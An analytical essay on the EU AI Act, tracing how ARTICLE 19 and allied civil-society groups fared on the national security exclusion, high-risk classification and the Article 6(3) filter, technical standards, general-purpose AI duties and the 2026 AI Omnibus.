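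The Act gives the EU's migration and border databases extra time to comply. They include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of these systems that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, though the bans in Article 5 apply regardless. Campaigners had asked Parliament to shorten this grace period considerably, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*. They did not get this, but the deadline improves on the 2021 proposal, which largely exempted existing systems indefinitely.

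The coalition won nothing on exports. Parliament's 2023 text would have stopped companies from exporting systems banned in the EU. The final Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose output is used there. It therefore does not stop a European company from selling a foreign police force a system that would be illegal in the EU. Exported high-risk systems do not have to meet the Act's requirements either.

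Supporters of leaving exports out of the Act's bans can argue that the Act regulates the EU's own market, and that a separate EU law on dual-use goods already requires licences for some surveillance exports. But that law does not follow the Act's list of bans. If lawmakers think a practice violates human dignity, it is hard to explain why European companies may supply the tools for it in other countries. Even so, an export ban might have only a modest effect on surveillance abroad, because buyers could turn to non-EU suppliers.

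### One face-matching system, three users

Suppose a company sells the same face-matching system to a city police force, a border agency and an intelligence service. Because the Act covers the police force and the border agency, the company must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, though the customers' own duties differ.

| | City police | Border agency | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
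| Example | Identifies a robber from recordings | Checks faces live at a border crossing | Looks for a suspected foreign spy |
| Status | High-risk | High-risk | Outside the Act |
| FRIA | Required, but not published | Required, but not published | Not required |
| Registration | Non-public section | Non-public section | None |
| Outside approval | Required for some searches | Not required by the Act | Not required by the Act |
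| Bans in Article 5 | Apply | Apply, but allow this use | Do not apply |

The Act normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities if they consider the check disproportionate. Article 111 gives systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply if they are already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect.

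The national security exclusion depends on what a system is used for. If the police borrow an intelligence service's system to investigate a burglary, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must make sure the system complies. The Act does not apply if an intelligence service borrows a police system to look for a spy. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that systems developed exclusively for national security are exempt "regardless of who uses them", which could mislead a police force that borrows one.

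Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both markets to build at least two versions, one compliant and one not. Recital 24 suggests that they need only one, since security services may use a compliant product without taking on the Act's duties. The exclusion may therefore harm the technology's quality less than the coalition feared, but it still frees security services from the bans and from assessing the effects on people's rights.

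Terrorism is the hardest case because it can fall under both law enforcement and national security. Police may use live facial recognition to prevent an attack, under the Act's safeguards, but the Court has also named terrorism as a threat to national security. The Act does not define national security. The Court distinguishes it from ordinary public security by the seriousness of the threat and the specific circumstances, but two governments could apply that test differently to the same protest movement. It is also unclear whether the Act applies when an intelligence service runs a search and gives the police only a name. Recital 24 covers changes in how a system is used but does not mention sharing the results.

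### Challenges to the exclusion

The AI Omnibus left the exclusion unchanged in 2026, according to the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. No challenge to it appears to have reached the Court of Justice. Only the bans and some other parts of the Act apply so far, so the exclusion has exempted security services from few duties. Hungary used ordinary police law to allow facial recognition at Budapest Pride, so it did not need the exclusion.

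A member state could have asked the Court of Justice to annul the exclusion within about two months of the Act's publication, but Iwańska and colleagues thought this might be "a lost battle", and the deadline passed in 2024. The remaining route is through a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the exclusion or whether it is valid. Someone would first have to find out that a security service had used AI on them, and secrecy makes that unlikely. Iwańska and colleagues also advised campaigners to seek national laws that apply the Act's requirements to security services. Any member state can pass such a law without waiting for the Court.

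## Who decides what is high-risk, and what general-purpose AI developers owe

Outside the bans and exemptions, a developer's duties depend mostly on whether its system is classified as high-risk. The 2021 proposal decided this mainly through lists, and ARTICLE 19 doubted that the lists matched the dangers.

### Can a list keep up with risk?

In its follow-up response to the proposal, ARTICLE 19 objected that the Commission had defined harm too narrowly, as harm to individuals. For example, emotion recognition software used by police may repeatedly flag members of a community whose expressions differ from those it treats as normal. People may never learn that they are on a watchlist, so they cannot prove an injury, even though the whole community receives more police attention. The proposed ban on manipulative AI covered only physical or psychological harm to a person. Lawmakers later extended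 it to significant harm to groups. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider whether a system disproportionately affects a particular group when it updates the high-risk list.

ARTICLE 19 also argued that risk depends on context. It wrote that a credit-scoring system for Denmark would have to work differently from one for Bulgaria, because such systems must reflect local inequality, past discrimination and access to credit. The argument for listing high-risk uses, as Annex III does, is that a list is predictable. A developer can check it before spending money on a product, and a regulator does not have to prove from scratch that software for assessing benefit claims can hurt people.

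A list also has to change as technology does. The 2021 joint statement made this its first goal, and ARTICLE 19 complained that the proposal contained no way to add bans. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. Adding an area or a ban requires legislation. Article 112 only requires the Commission to review the bans and Annex III every year and report its findings.

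This is less flexible than the coalition wanted, but there is a good reason to leave bans to elected lawmakers. If the Commission could add bans on its own, it might also gain the power to remove them. ARTICLE 19 itself had asked for a "democratic, inclusive and rigorous process".

In 2026, the AI Omnibus added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations including ARTICLE 19, accused lawmakers of sidestepping the review required by Article 112. That charge is weak, because adding the bans after a review would still have required legislation. The organisations' complaint that the Commission had not properly consulted the people affected is stronger.

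### The filter in Article 6(3)

During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council both added a filter that would exempt some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules. ARTICLE 19 signed the July 2023 statement calling for the filter's removal. The signatories feared a shift to "self-regulation" in which large companies would play down the risks of their own products, according to the copy published by Amnesty International.

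Companies had a reasonable case for a filter. Annex III covers broad areas such as recruitment and education, where much software does only clerical work. Recital 53 gives two examples, a tool that finds duplicate applications and one that improves the wording of a finished document. A full risk management system for a duplicate finder would cost money and protect almost nobody, and the expense would burden small firms most.

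The coalition wanted to return to the Commission's original list. That would have been clearer, but it would have ignored differences of context, which ARTICLE 19 had criticised in 2021. The harder question is who should judge the context, since a developer has a financial interest in the answer. Parliament's 2023 text would have made providers notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object. The final Act lets the provider decide. A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of the following:

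- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

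Software for sorting CVs starts out as high-risk because Annex III covers AI for analysing and filtering job applications. If it only copies names, dates and qualifications into a table, it probably performs a narrow procedural task and can use the filter. If it ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job, it profiles them and remains high-risk, even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

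A tool that moves applications without a required licence into a separate folder is harder to classify. If recruiters never open the folder, the software has in effect rejected those applicants, but the company could still call this preparatory work because the software checks one fact and predicts nothing. Even the tool that fills in a table can keep someone from getting a job if it fails to recognise a foreign diploma.

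A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. Authorities can demand the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The coalition's warning of decisions "without accountability or oversight" therefore does not apply to the final Act. But nobody has to check the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale, so regulators and researchers depend heavily on the database to find doubtful cases.

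### Who writes the technical standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but does not specify how accurate a CV-ranking tool, for example, must be. The Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply this detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one of these as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

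ARTICLE 19 drew on its work in internet standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where it had found that most participants came from technical communities and knew little about human rights, and that business interests had great influence. Developing a single standard could take two years or more, and groups that wanted a say had to pay for staff, travel and membership. ARTICLE 19 also pointed out that Parliament cannot veto the resulting standards.

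Providers are allowed to ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, but ARTICLE 19 argued, citing the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, that following a standard is often cheaper and easier. A private committee could therefore decide in practice how thoroughly a company must test hiring software for discrimination. This is one of ARTICLE 19's strongest arguments, because it identifies a political choice that can be mistaken for a technical one. But ARTICLE 19 went too far in writing that providers could follow standards "instead of" the Act's requirements, because an authority can still show that a system breaks the law even if it follows the standards.

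The counterargument is that engineers cannot build to a word like "appropriate". They need test methods and thresholds, and lawmakers have neither the time nor the expertise to write them for every product. Delays to standards over the past few years support this. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

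The Act also partly answers ARTICLE 19. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. This keeps a public body responsible for the hardest choices, if the Commission is willing to use the power.

The standards are far behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The other standards were still in development that month.

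The consumer body ANEC, a civil society group that helped draft the 2021 joint statement, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But ANEC specialises in standards and receives EU funding for that work, so its presence does not show that a group like ARTICLE 19 could easily take part.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman about how the Commission ensures that the development of AI standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the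 Commission, but they support ARTICLE 19's complaint about closed procedures. The Commission has also proposed a new general law on standardisation, which Adach discusses in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the technology group OpenForum Europe.

### What affected people gained

The 2021 proposal gave people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The final Act gives them both rights and adds duties for deployers, though each falls short of what the signatories of the July 2023 statement wanted.

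| Demand | What the Act provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRIAs by all deployers of high-risk systems, with publication and public involvement | FRIAs by public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Most private employers are exempt; no duty to consult affected people; only public authorities publish a summary |
| Registration by all deployers of high-risk systems, and of all AI in the public sector | Public authorities register their use of high-risk systems | Private deployers do not register; police and migration entries are secret |
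| Complaints by individuals and public interest groups | Anyone, including an organisation, can complain to a market surveillance authority | No right to a decision on the complaint |
| Information about AI-assisted decisions | A right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers only high-risk systems in Annex III and decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
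| Effective remedies | Consumer groups can bring collective actions | No new right for individuals to sue |

These rights only partly help a woman whom a private company rejects after a high-risk tool has ranked her CV. The company must tell her that it used the tool, and she can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority. But the company does not have to conduct a FRIA or register its use of the tool, so she could not have looked up that use before applying. If the tool's provider has relied on the Article 6(3) filter, the Act does not entitle her to the notice or the explanation either.

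Limiting FRIAs mainly to public services can be defended because the assessments are demanding for small firms and people can rarely avoid dealing with the state. Leaving out employers is harder to defend. Lawmakers put recruitment in Annex III because it can shape a person's career and livelihood. Even where the Act requires a FRIA, deployers do not have to abandon a system that turns out to be risky. They must describe the risks and their plans for dealing with them, then notify the market surveillance authority.

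### General-purpose AI

ARTICLE 19 said little about general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Commission's proposal had no rules for it, and the 2021 joint statement contained no demands about it. The coalition set out a more detailed position in a letter to members of Parliament on 25 October 2022, published as Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Ten organisations signed the letter, including EDRi, Access Now and the Future of Life Institute, but ARTICLE 19 did not.

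The letter's signatories reasoned that a few rich companies build systems on which hundreds of other products depend. A flaw in one of these systems can reappear in a chatbot, a translation service and a decision-making tool, and the businesses that build those products usually cannot inspect or change the underlying model. The signatories therefore asked lawmakers to make providers of general-purpose AI meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and accuracy testing. Deployers would remain responsible for what they control, such as human oversight.

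In July 2023, ARTICLE 19 signed a statement that called, in one sentence, for "a clear set of obligations" for general-purpose AI providers, so that the burden would not fall mainly on smaller companies and users. ARTICLE 19 does not appear to have published a detailed position of its own on these models during the negotiations. This is a noticeable gap for a free-expression organisation, given how many people now use them to find information and write.

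Articles 51 to 55 set two levels of duties:

- **All GPAI models:** Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.
- **Models with systemic risk:** Providers must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, although the provider can contest this. The Commission can designate other models.

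These rules meet the July 2023 demand, at least formally. They give the signatories of the 2022 letter only part of what they sought, because most providers have to produce documents rather than run tests. The two levels are defensible, since strict rules for every model might have burdened small developers whose models pose little danger. But computing power is a rough guide to risk, and a smaller model can still produce discriminatory results when an employer uses it to assess applicants.

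The European Parliament says the Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead, but it creates no presumption of compliance. One of its commitments requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently assuring the management of systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

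ARTICLE 19 returned to the subject in the June 2026 joint position, this time warning against excessive liability. The nine organisations argued that a provider should not break the new bans merely because someone can bypass its general-purpose system's safeguards. They feared that companies would otherwise block lawful sexual expression and health information. The final wording largely reflects their argument, since a breach depends on whether the abuse was reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards were adequate.

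### What the AI Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the regulation itself. The European Parliament's briefing wrongly gives 29 May as the adoption date. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

Its supporters had a practical case, because standards were missing and some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what regulators expected, and might have had to redo the work later. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time. Machinery makers objected to following two overlapping sets of safety rules. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery to the machinery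 law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

In their joint position, ARTICLE 19 and its eight partners urged Parliament to reject the whole package. They argued that the EU should have supplied guidance and funded its regulators instead of postponing people's protection. According to the paper, the most significant contributions came from Access Now, Amnesty International, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch, so ARTICLE 19 was probably not a main author. ARTICLE 19 had warned in 2021 against relying on standards, and the lack of them was now a reason to delay the Act.

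The delay for Annex III systems is 16 months, not 15 as the joint position states. It may last much longer for some products, because a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from most of the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly or public authorities use it. Under recital 39, the exemption also covers later copies of a model if at least one unit was sold before that date. A company could therefore launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers. EDRi and its partners were right that this gives companies an incentive to rush products out, although software that changes often may soon lose the exemption.

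The campaign prevented, or helped prevent, one serious loss. The Commission had proposed that providers using the Article 6(3) filter no longer register their systems. Lawmakers kept registration under Article 49(2) but removed from the public entry the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The entry still includes the condition on which the provider relies. A researcher could learn that a CV tool supposedly performs a "narrow procedural task", but would have to ask the company or a regulator for the provider's reasons.

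Fundamental rights impact assessments also survived. Deployers may now refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves duplicate work, but the joint position warned that some deployers might treat the data protection assessment as a substitute. That assessment may contain little about whether a benefits system wrongly refuses people help.

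The Omnibus also requires equality bodies and similar authorities to request documents through market surveillance authorities, which could slow their investigations, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. But the Omnibus strengthened the duty of companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems to share information with the businesses that build on those models, by naming models explicitly and making violations punishable by fines. This moves the Act closer to the coalition's 2023 demand on GPAI.

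More broadly, the joint position warned that companies would learn to get rules reopened before they apply. The Omnibus sets fixed dates and requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. If CEN and CENELEC miss their deadlines again, companies can argue for delay on the same grounds in 2027.
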